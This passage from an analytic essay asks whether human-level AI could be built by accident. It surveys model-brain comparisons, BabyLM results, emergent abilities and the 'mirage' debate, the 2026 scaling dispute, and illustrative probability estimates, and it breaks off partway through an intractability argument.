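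Trial and error needs a way to check results, which limits where it works. A program can check a proof much more easily than a business plan. Animals cope when it is unclear what the right move was or which action led to the reward, but models are still poor at this.

### Matching models to brain recordings

Neuroscientists have tried to compare the inner workings of models and people directly. The usual method has four steps:

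1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity.
2. Researchers run the same text through a language model and record the activity of its units.
3. Using part of the data, they find the weighted sum of the model's activity that best predicts the recording at each place in the brain.
4. They test those predictions on the rest of the data.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings in this way. The best was GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which predicted all the variation in one set that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, and the team took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even networks with random weights predicted brain activity well.

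The problem was in step 4. In one of the three experiments, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the data contained one brain image per sentence. The researchers picked the test sentences at random, so other sentences from the same passage were often in the data used for fitting. Brain activity drifts slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the words, so images taken close together look alike. A model could therefore score well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that did only this, with no information about the words, and it scored higher than GPT2-XL.

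The same group then reanalysed all three sets of recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The wordless model accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's success on the first set, over half on the second and nearly all on the third. When the researchers held back whole passages for testing, the wordless model necessarily scored zero, and GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed clearly above zero. Models that predict the next word no longer had a consistent advantage over models that fill in gaps using the words on both sides. Features such as a sentence's length and its place in the passage explained the success of the random networks.

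Models that take context into account still predicted brain activity better than fixed lists of word meanings did. But in the passage-reading experiment, Feghhi and colleagues could explain most of GPT2-XL's remaining score with sentence length, sentence position and a fixed list of word meanings. Sentence structure and the meaning of words in context added only a little.

The criticism of Schrimpf's method seriously weakens one very influential study, but not the whole field. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of people listening to a story. They reported that the brain, like a language model, predicts the next word and shows a surprise response when the prediction is wrong. Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, pointed out in *Open reviews*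 (2025) that their study had held back continuous stretches of the recording for testing. He agreed with the criticism of Schrimpf's method, but noted that another team had also found a link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity, using groups of about a hundred people, whereas Schrimpf's groups had ten or fewer.

Later studies have tried to show more than a correlation. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared the order in which models and brains process a word. A network's layers run in sequence, and the early layers tended to match early brain responses, while deeper layers matched later ones. This match in timing was better in larger models and in models that could use more of the preceding text, and the predictability of the words did not explain it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers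 trained models to match brain recordings badly while keeping their ability to model text. These models did worse on tests of grammar and other linguistic skills than models that had similar extra training but kept the match.

The second result is more useful because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. It suggests that the information models share with brains is information that language requires. It doesn't show that models and brains compute that information in the same way. Over a year, a calendar would predict a garden thermometer's readings quite well, though it tracks days rather than heat. Antonello and Huth (2024) make a related point in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* Learning to predict words may uncover features of language that are useful for almost any purpose, so a brain could share those features without having learned them by prediction.

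*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT-2 XL failed to predict parts of the brain's response to stories, most of which concerned social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on those subjects improved the match. One would expect this improvement if GPT-2 XL, a weak model by current standards, lacked knowledge rather than being built on the wrong principle. The study used only stories, however, and other kinds of text might reveal other gaps.

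### Errors that follow probability

A system's mistakes can reveal more about its methods than its successes do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that if a model's abilities grew out of next-token prediction, it should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person decodes it by moving every letter back by that number, whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It also did better on common versions of a task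 than on rare ones. A shift of 13 is used over a hundred times as often on the internet as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did much better with 13, although the two are equally hard.

A month after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason in writing, the same researchers repeated some of the tests on it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a large improvement. For instance, o1 could form acronyms from the second letters of words as reliably as from the first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

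*Strategy-Induct* (2026) had models work out a general strategy from example questions, then put that strategy in the prompt. This helped most with the unusual shifts, possibly because the strategy explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. So at least part of the models' weakness was in choosing a method, which they could often carry out once they had it.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model can decode any shift cipher by writing a few lines of code, so the errors are poor evidence of what models can't do. They better support the claim that a training objective leaves traces in the learned mechanism long after developers add other kinds of training.

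The traces do not by themselves make models unlike people, because people also sometimes choose a likely answer over a correct one. They accept bad arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and volunteers in a study by Russin and colleagues made more mistakes when a made-up order of animals contradicted the real one. Models differ in how strong this effect is and where it appears, since few people who had learned to decode a cipher would do it four times as well when the message was an ordinary sentence.

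Researchers have also used the amount that models write as evidence that their reasoning is similar to people's. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that models wrote more reasoning on the problems that took people longer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether accuracy depended on the written reasoning. They made one model write more reasoning, less, or none on six of the same tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers.

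Vankov's team suggest that models write more about hard problems because their training examples for hard problems were longer. That seems plausible for easy tasks, where the network can evidently find the answer without writing anything down. But one model and six short tasks are too little evidence to extend the conclusion to research mathematics.

### Reading the same passage twice

People and models differ most clearly in memory. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared 100 volunteers with GPT-2 on the same task. The volunteers read short passages from spoken stories, one word at a time, and sometimes had to guess the next word. Each passage then repeated without a break, up to three more times.

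On the first reading of one passage, the words that people guessed easily were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second reading and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each reading, whereas GPT-2's predictions were nearly perfect after one.

The researchers traced this to particular attention heads from the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards. When a word recurs, these heads find what followed it earlier, which lets the network copy long passages exactly. The researchers then biased the sixth layer towards recent words, with the bias fading over distance roughly as human memory does. They set the strength of the bias using people's guesses on one passage, and GPT-2's predictions became more like people's on the other passages too.

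A fairly small adjustment removed much of the difference, which suggests that the two systems had a good deal in common apart from memory. But the adjustment had to make the model worse. More generally, models may become less like humans as they improve. Vaidya and colleagues cite work by Oh and Schuler showing that larger language models are better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people take to read it. Scaling seems to take models past human performance in some respects without their ever working the way humans do.

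### A hundred million words

By the age of 13, a child may have heard or read about 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares this with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. Since a token is usually a bit shorter than a word, Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as much text as the child had heard or read.

Driving gives a similar ratio. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised practice for a licence, which comes to 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Transformer, Waymo's self-driving cars have covered over 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The real miles alone are more than 100,000 times the learner's. The comparison isn't quite fair to Waymo, because the learner has already spent sixteen years seeing, moving and crossing roads, but it does illustrate how people bring what they have learned in one setting to the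 next.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, tests what a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. In its main track, entrants can train their models on at most 100 million words, taken from sources such as speech to children, story books and film subtitles. One of the tests, BLiMP, pairs each grammatical sentence with a slightly altered ungrammatical one and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

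*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but fell short of both Llama and people on broader tests of understanding. In the main track, no new entry beat the organisers' best version of the previous year's winning design. Research at the workshop also found that models with as much training as these entries were well behind children at grasping what a speaker implies.

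The 2026 contest added a track for Dutch and Chinese as well as English, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain. In the main track, the best English score on BLiMP was 80.75% in early May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives scores on several tests for models that trained on 100 million words. The new design in the table learns for itself how to split words into pieces:

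| Test | Guessing | GPT-2's design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Whether a category's properties apply to its members | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| General knowledge of the world | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| Which objects are in which box after several moves | 20% | 17% | 22% |

A network can evidently learn a lot of grammar from as much language as a child gets, which counts against the old claim that grammar must be largely inborn. Wilcox and other organisers of the contest (2025) reached a similar conclusion, but added that no entry had yet learned grammar by a mechanism that humans could plausibly use. Everything below the first row of the table is close to guesswork.

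Children learn about boxes by putting things in them, which may explain much of the gap. Adding pictures to the training data has not closed it so far. The only new entry in the 2025 track for text and images scored below the organisers' own models, but the image data came in a fixed form that may have held entrants back, so this result is weak evidence about whether pictures help.

Evolution could also have given children a head start, through a better learning rule or a brain already adapted to the sort of world they live in. It can't have supplied the missing text, because the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, too few to store trillions of tokens. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in a human world. Whichever it is, current training methods don't reproduce it. Their success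 is therefore evidence that a different rule, which needs much more data, is simple, but not that the human learning rule is.

Sample efficiency also affects whether models count as human-level. A new employee learns an office's habits in a few weeks from a few hundred conversations. A system that needed a hundred thousand times as many conversations would not perform about as well as people across the range of mental tasks, even if it were excellent at mathematics. Models partly compensate by learning from examples in their prompts, but they seldom retain what they learn this way.

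### Whether copying counts

Critics of the accident argument can accept every finding so far and still object that language models copy. People spent thousands of years working out arithmetic, law and physics, and wrote the results down. A system that absorbs those results shows that thought is easy to imitate once it exists, but not that it is easy to create.

Someone who infers from language models that human thought is simple has to explain why the simplicity isn't just in copying the results of that thought. Gwern answered that written language carries traces of the thinking behind it, such as logic and reasoning about causes and other people's motives, and that a network has to recover that thinking to predict the text well. There is some evidence that networks do recover what lies behind a text. In 2022, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello,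 without giving it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and the model used this representation to choose legal moves.

But a network can also predict well from a badly wrong representation of the world. In a later study, a model learned to give almost perfect turn-by-turn directions for New York City, but when the researchers reconstructed the map the model had learned, it contained many impossible streets. Such a model could give good directions for years and then fail when a road closed. Good predictions show that a model has recovered enough of the process behind the text to predict it, which may be much less than the whole process.

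A stronger form of the objection is that models can never go beyond what people have already thought. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compared a language model to a very dense net that will always have small holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit networks of concepts that can change after training. The company showcased a design for a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and thought its design looked similar. Scientists had published papers on such structures for decades, so neither design was clear evidence of invention.

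The local smoothing proof is much better evidence, because nobody had written it down before. The physics calculations were unpublished too. So it is no longer credible that models only reproduce what people put into them. The proof still depended heavily on human work, including the statement of the conjecture, the concepts it uses and the techniques that mathematicians had tried on it. A human mathematician would have depended on the same work, but the first people to do mathematics had no earlier mathematics to draw on.

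Reinforcement learning still depends on human text. A network with random weights that chooses among 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. It would practically never earn a reward, so training would have nothing to reinforce. But if training on human text has already raised the model's success rate to one in a hundred, reinforcement learning can raise it further.

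Games are different because even when two beginners play chess, one of them usually wins, so there is something to learn from the first game. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules, played against itself and learned to beat the best chess programs without studying any human games. This is creation in the critics' sense, but in a small world with fixed rules and a clear winner.

The objection matters much less for step 3. Developers who want human-level AI have the library, and using it is consistent with the argument. Copying even makes accidental reproduction more likely in one way, because developers can copy an ability without knowing that the text contains it. The objection would matter again if some human ability left too few traces in text, pictures or recordings for a network to recover it. The way a child works out which of its experiences are worth learning from may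 leave almost none, unlike the ability to hold a conversation, which leaves plenty.

### The dispute over scaling in 2026

Several well-known researchers think something of this kind is missing, and investors have given them a lot of money to look for it. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 after serving as its chief AI scientist, said before leaving, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. LeCun wants a system to watch the world and predict a compressed summary of what comes next, rather than every pixel or word. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and use the first to test plans in advance. A robot running an early version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

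David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning research behind AlphaZero, left DeepMind in 2026 and raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. He hopes to exceed human ability with systems that learn from experience and play instead of imitating human data. If he succeeds outside games, he will have answered the copying objection. As of July 2026, the company had no product and did not expect one soon.

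Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the first people to show what scaling could do, calls the years up to 2020 an age of research and the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field is now back to research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach human-level AI with some innovation, but he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

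These opinions are informed, but most of the people who hold them are raising money or running a company based on them. The mathematics and physics results came after these statements and support the scalers on problems with checkable answers. They have little bearing on LeCun's complaint, which is about acting in the physical world and learning from little experience. LeCun also used the word "just", and developers already do more than enlarge their models, so the present approach could reach human-level AI and his sentence would still be technically correct.

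The dispute matters for the accident argument because the two approaches differ in how much a builder must understand. Someone could find Hassabis's missing ideas by trying variations on a working system, as Turing expected, without knowing why they worked. LeCun's plan has separate parts for predicting, planning and acting, and the designer must know what each part is for.

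## What it would mean to build human-level AI by accident

Hassabis and LeCun are both trying to build human-level AI, so if either succeeds, the result won't be an accident in the way that a spilled drink is. But human-level AI could be an accident in at least four senses:

- Unintended: the builders were aiming at something else.
- Unexplained: they aimed at it and got it, but can't say why it works.
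- Unforeseen: they aimed at it but did not know when it would come.
- Unnoticed: they had built it and did not realise.

### Mould, rubber and steam

In September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday and found mould in one of his dishes of bacteria. The bacteria near the mould had died. Penicillin, the substance the mould produced, became the standard example of an unintended discovery, but Fleming had spent years looking for things that kill bacteria, which helps explain why a spoiled dish interested him. The physicist John Tyndall had seen mould hold back bacteria in the 1870s and had not followed it up. Fleming made little progress towards a medicine, and more than ten years passed before Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford used penicillin to treat infections. Biochemists took until the 1950s and 1960s to work out that it stops bacteria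 from building their cell walls.

Charles Goodyear spent about five years mixing raw rubber with one substance after another, looking for a way to stop it going sticky in summer and brittle in winter. According to the usual story, he found one in 1839, when a piece mixed with sulphur touched a hot stove and charred like leather instead of melting. He could not have predicted when he would succeed, and he could not have explained afterwards why sulphur and heat had worked. The sulphur ties long, chain-like molecules together, and most chemists did not accept that such molecules existed until about 1930.

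Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and other physicists developed it into thermodynamics around 1850. By then James Watt and other engineers had made engines several times as efficient as Newcomen's. The early engineers worked without this theory, but they intended to build steam engines and knew when their engines were running.

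| | Unintended | Unexplained | Unforeseen | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Yes | For about 30 years | Yes | By Tyndall, and partly by Fleming |
| Vulcanised rubber | No | For about 90 years | Yes | No |
| Steam engine | No | For over a century | Unclear | No |
| Human-level AI, if OpenAI builds it | No | Almost certainly | Possibly | Possibly |

OpenAI is in Goodyear's position because its charter commits it to trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company therefore can't produce human-level AI unintentionally, but it could still do so in a particular training run if its staff expected only a better programming assistant. They almost certainly couldn't fully explain the result, because they choose what to reward and training sets the weights. Whether they would foresee or notice it depends on how well developers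 can predict and measure what their models can do.

### Abilities nobody trained for

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), working at OpenAI, trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they describe fitting a weighted sum of the units' activity to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They were surprised to find that the sum used very few of the units. One unit alone classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers fixed this unit at a positive value, the network wrote mostly glowing reviews.

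OpenAI announced the result in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, which said the team was "very surprised" that predicting characters had led the network to the concept of sentiment. But the researchers had been looking for a representation of sentiment and had chosen reviews as the training text for that reason. They had not expected to find it concentrated in a single unit, and they could not explain why it was.

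Two years later, GPT-2 turned out to be able to summarise and translate a little. Radford, Wu and colleagues had trained it only to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, as they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, barely more than the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:", the score fell to 15.0.

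To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 some pairs of English and French sentences and then a new sentence to translate. From French into English it scored 11.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. The result was poor, but it surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text. They checked and found only about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Some of it came with a translation, as when a journalist quotes a French politician and then gives the English.

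The researchers had guessed that a large enough model would learn to do the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, since this would help it predict the text. They wanted a model with many abilities, but they had not planned for French to be one of them.

GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt was also not entirely an accident. Gwern called it unpredicted and pointed out that nobody had designed the network for it. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) explains that earlier models had shown a weak form of this ability, and that GPT-3's developers built it partly to test whether the ability would grow with size.

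One test of GPT-3 used words with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". After 100 examples, GPT-3 recovered the original word 67% of the time. It did much worse with one example, and could rarely do the task with none. Its weights stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the examples in the prompt. Even with 100 examples, it could not restore a word whose letters had been reversed. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data.

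Reinforcement learning has produced unplanned methods as well as unplanned abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers and a required layout. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's answers became longer and more accurate as training went on, and it began to go back over what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

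*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the DeepSeek models, notes that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text, and people often correct themselves in writing, so the rewards may have strengthened a tendency it already had. DeepSeek got the better reasoning it wanted, but it hadn't specified that the model should get there by writing more and checking its work. R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek added further stages of training to fix these problems.

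A more worrying example came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. The model was very good at finding software weaknesses that an attacker could use. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Tests revealed the skill, and Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses before such models became widely available. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* says the skill came along "somewhat incidentally", and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported similar results with his company's coding model.

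Breaking into software is close to programming, so a developer who trains a model to find and fix bugs should expect it to get better at finding the bugs that attackers exploit. The skill was unintended, but not very mysterious. The same is true to some extent of all these cases. The developers aimed at something broad, such as predicting any text or solving any coding problem, and got particular abilities that they hadn't listed.

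Developers can also fail to notice an ability because a model may show it only when given the right prompt. GPT-2 wrote worse summaries without "TL;DR:" in the prompt, so a tester who had not thought of adding it would have underestimated the model. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that it solved more multi-step problems if the prompt told it to think step by step. Gwern complained that the usual test scores would not have led anyone to expect GPT-3's range of creative writing, which people discovered by playing with it.

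### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Researchers often call such abilities "emergent", but they don't all mean the same thing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions in use. Some researchers mean an ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, and others mean one that appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. An ability that nobody explicitly trained for can appear gradually. GPT-3's scores on most of the scrambled-word tasks rose fairly smoothly from the smaller versions of the model to the largest.

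In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. *Emergence* (2025) counts 137 such abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix. One was arithmetic with short numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights scored 1% on an arithmetic test, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

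In another test, a model had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3 and studied this failure, suspected that more size would not be enough because the model reads only from left to right. This suspicion was wrong, since Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and also reads from left to right, later did better than guessing.

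In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose that a task takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If the steps are independent:

chance of solving the task = (chance of getting one step right)¹⁰

Now suppose that a developer builds six models, each ten times as large as the last, and that each increase in size adds about ten percentage points to the accuracy on a single step. These numbers are invented:

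| Model | Accuracy on one step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 6 | 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Accuracy on one step rises steadily, but a graph of the last column stays close to zero for three models and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the second model would probably score exactly zero and seem to lack the ability.

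Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% picks the wrong one and scores nothing, while a model that gives it 51% gets full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They also made jumps appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them more harshly.

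Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. They had found that models assigned more probability to the right answers well before their scores improved, but pointed out that knowing this did not let anyone predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### Whether smooth progress rules out an accident

*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), published by Stanford HAI at Schaeffer's university, concluded from his result that readers need not worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence", another name for roughly human-level AI. Schaeffer said that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

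That would follow if people knew what to measure. In the invented example, someone who had recorded the accuracy on one step for the first three models could extend the line and predict the other three quite well, but a record of only whole tasks solved would have given them little basis for a prediction. The task in that example has ten known steps, whereas nobody has a list of everything human-level AI requires, let alone a smooth measure for each item.

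"Mirage" is also a misleading word when the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A model that completes only eight of the ten steps needed to break into a computer network does no harm. Improving from 80% to 99% on each step could then make a big difference to other people, even though nothing inside the model had changed suddenly.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that smoother scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. For example, networks of the same size that start from different random weights can end up in two groups, one that has learned a task and one that hasn't. A developer might then know the chance of success at a given size but not whether the next training run will succeed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

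Overall progress can also be faster than a smooth trend would predict. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses a combined score on many tests to argue that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview. But progress arriving several months early is a much smaller surprise than human-level AI arriving with no warning.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raise a different objection to predictions of this kind. Their weak scaling hypothesis, which is testable, is only that error keeps falling with more computing power, as in OpenAI's formula. Their strong hypothesis is that new abilities unexpectedly appear as the error falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

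The test of word meanings shows why belief in scaling is hard to disprove. When PaLM passed where GPT-3 had failed, believers could count the result as support for scaling. If PaLM had failed too, they could have said it was still too small.

This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but believers can make the claim testable by making specific predictions. In 2020, Gwern guessed from the graphs that models with 10 trillion weights would pass many tests of common sense. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to publish more such predictions in advance, along with their scoring methods. Until that is common, examples of surprising abilities are weak evidence that scaling will supply what is still missing, because people remember the surprises better than the abilities that never appeared.

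Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests made for people measure the same thing in a model. A person who does well on one kind of reasoning test usually does well on others, so a few scores are a good guide to the rest. But a model can get a high IQ score without having the other abilities that usually go with it in people. A developer could therefore announce human-level AI too early, or have it for some time without being sure.

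### Which accidents need thought to be simple

Training normally produces abilities that nobody has explained. Researchers have traced a few mechanisms, such as the curve that Claude uses to count characters when breaking lines, but they found that one long after models had gained the ability. Training could also produce a human-level system that nobody has explained, whether or not human thought is simple. If anything, this kind of accident is more likely if thought is complicated, because a simple mechanism would be easier to recognise inside the network.

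AI systems have also gained unforeseen abilities, though many of the sudden jumps result only from how the tests are scored. GPT-2's ability in French surprised the people who trained it, and GPT-3's builders did not foresee that a larger model of the same type would pass the test of word meanings. Unforeseen abilities don't require simplicity either. A system with many interdependent parts could improve for years with little visible effect and then, within a short time, begin to complete whole tasks, as in the ten-step example.

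Developers have overlooked particular abilities for a year or more, as with GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. A system that could do nearly everything a person can would be harder to overlook, since customers would be using it for real work. But the last ability it gained might be mundane, such as remembering how an office likes its reports laid out. People might then argue for years about whether the system had reached human level, and agree on a date only in retrospect, however simple or complicated the mind is.

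The simplicity of human cognition matters most to whether human-level AI could be built unintentionally. Developers have often produced abilities they didn't intend, but each time they were training a model for a broad, closely related task. To produce the whole range of human abilities unintentionally, they would have to assemble everything those abilities require while pursuing some other goal. A company that only wanted a better programming assistant might do this if one general learning method and enough varied experience are sufficient. But if human abilities require dozens of separately designed parts, nobody will assemble them all while trying to make something else.

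Even if someone built human-level AI by accident, human thought could still be complicated, because a machine's design can differ from the brain's as a plane's does from a bird's. Anyone who found an easy design by accident would have to find it before the companies that are looking for one on purpose, which have more money and computing power than almost anyone else.

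## How likely accidental human-level AI is, and what that means for forecasts

Competition from companies that want human-level AI makes an unintended success unlikely, but the other kinds of accident could be much more likely. A rough way to estimate each is to multiply three numbers:

chance of an accident = S × F × A

- S is the chance that a short learning rule is enough for human-level AI, given data and computing power that developers could get.
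- F is the chance that ordinary development finds such a rule by 2050, if one exists. Ordinary development means trying variations and keeping what scores better, without a theory of thought.
- A is the chance that the result counts as an accident in the chosen sense, if developers find the rule.

The table shows this calculation for an optimist and a sceptic about simplicity. All the numbers are invented, and both people use the same values of A.

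| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule is enough (S) | 70% | 15% |
| Developers find it by 2050 (F) | 80% | 40% |
| Both (S × F) | 56% | 6% |
| Both, and nobody can explain the result (A = 95%) | 53% | 6% |
| Both, and the developers did not expect it from that training run (A = 50%) | 28% | 3% |
| Both, and nobody recognises it for six months (A = 30%) | 17% | 2% |
| Both, and the developers were aiming at something else (A = 2%) | 1% | 0.1% |

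The optimist's figures are about nine times the sceptic's, but both consider an unexplained success nearly fifty times as likely as an unintended one. So two people who disagree about whether accidental human-level AI is likely may agree about the mind but mean different things by "accidental".

The three numbers also depend on one another. If a reader thinks the optimist and the sceptic are equally likely to be right, the combined chance for S and F is the average of 56% and 6%, which is 31%. Averaging their values for S (42.5%) and F (60%) before multiplying gives about 26%, which is too low because it ignores the link between the two. If a short rule is enough, the optimist was probably right about the mind, and the optimist also expects such a rule to be easier to find. A can change with S too, because a small team with other aims would be more likely to hit upon a very short rule, but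 researchers might also explain such a rule sooner.

The formula leaves out routes to human-level AI that don't need a short rule. The sceptic thinks there is an 85% chance that no such rule exists. Suppose that in that case developers still have a 30% chance of succeeding by 2050, by combining many separately designed parts, and that 70% of such successes would be unexplained. That adds 0.85 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 18 percentage points, to the sceptic's 6%. On these assumptions, if human-level AI arrives by 2050, even the sceptic should think there is about a 75% chance that it will be unexplained.

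F is the number that money can raise. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that the industry would invest perhaps $600 billion in AI in 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026) uses "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, to mean roughly human-level AI. But no amount of money would help if the search were mathematically hopeless.

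### A proof that learning from people is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no one could find a program that reproduces human thought by learning from examples of human behaviour. They accept that a machine could think in principle, because they regard thought as a form of computation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with far better conditions than real developers have. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is another string of bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, people might display only those in a smaller set B_s. The engineer can draw examples of situations and human responses from a distribution D. The examples contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of at most K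 bits for which:

chance that the program's behaviour is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If people might take any of four actions out of a thousand possible ones, guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time, and a program that succeeds 0.5% of the time could be good enough. The learning method also doesn't have to work every time.

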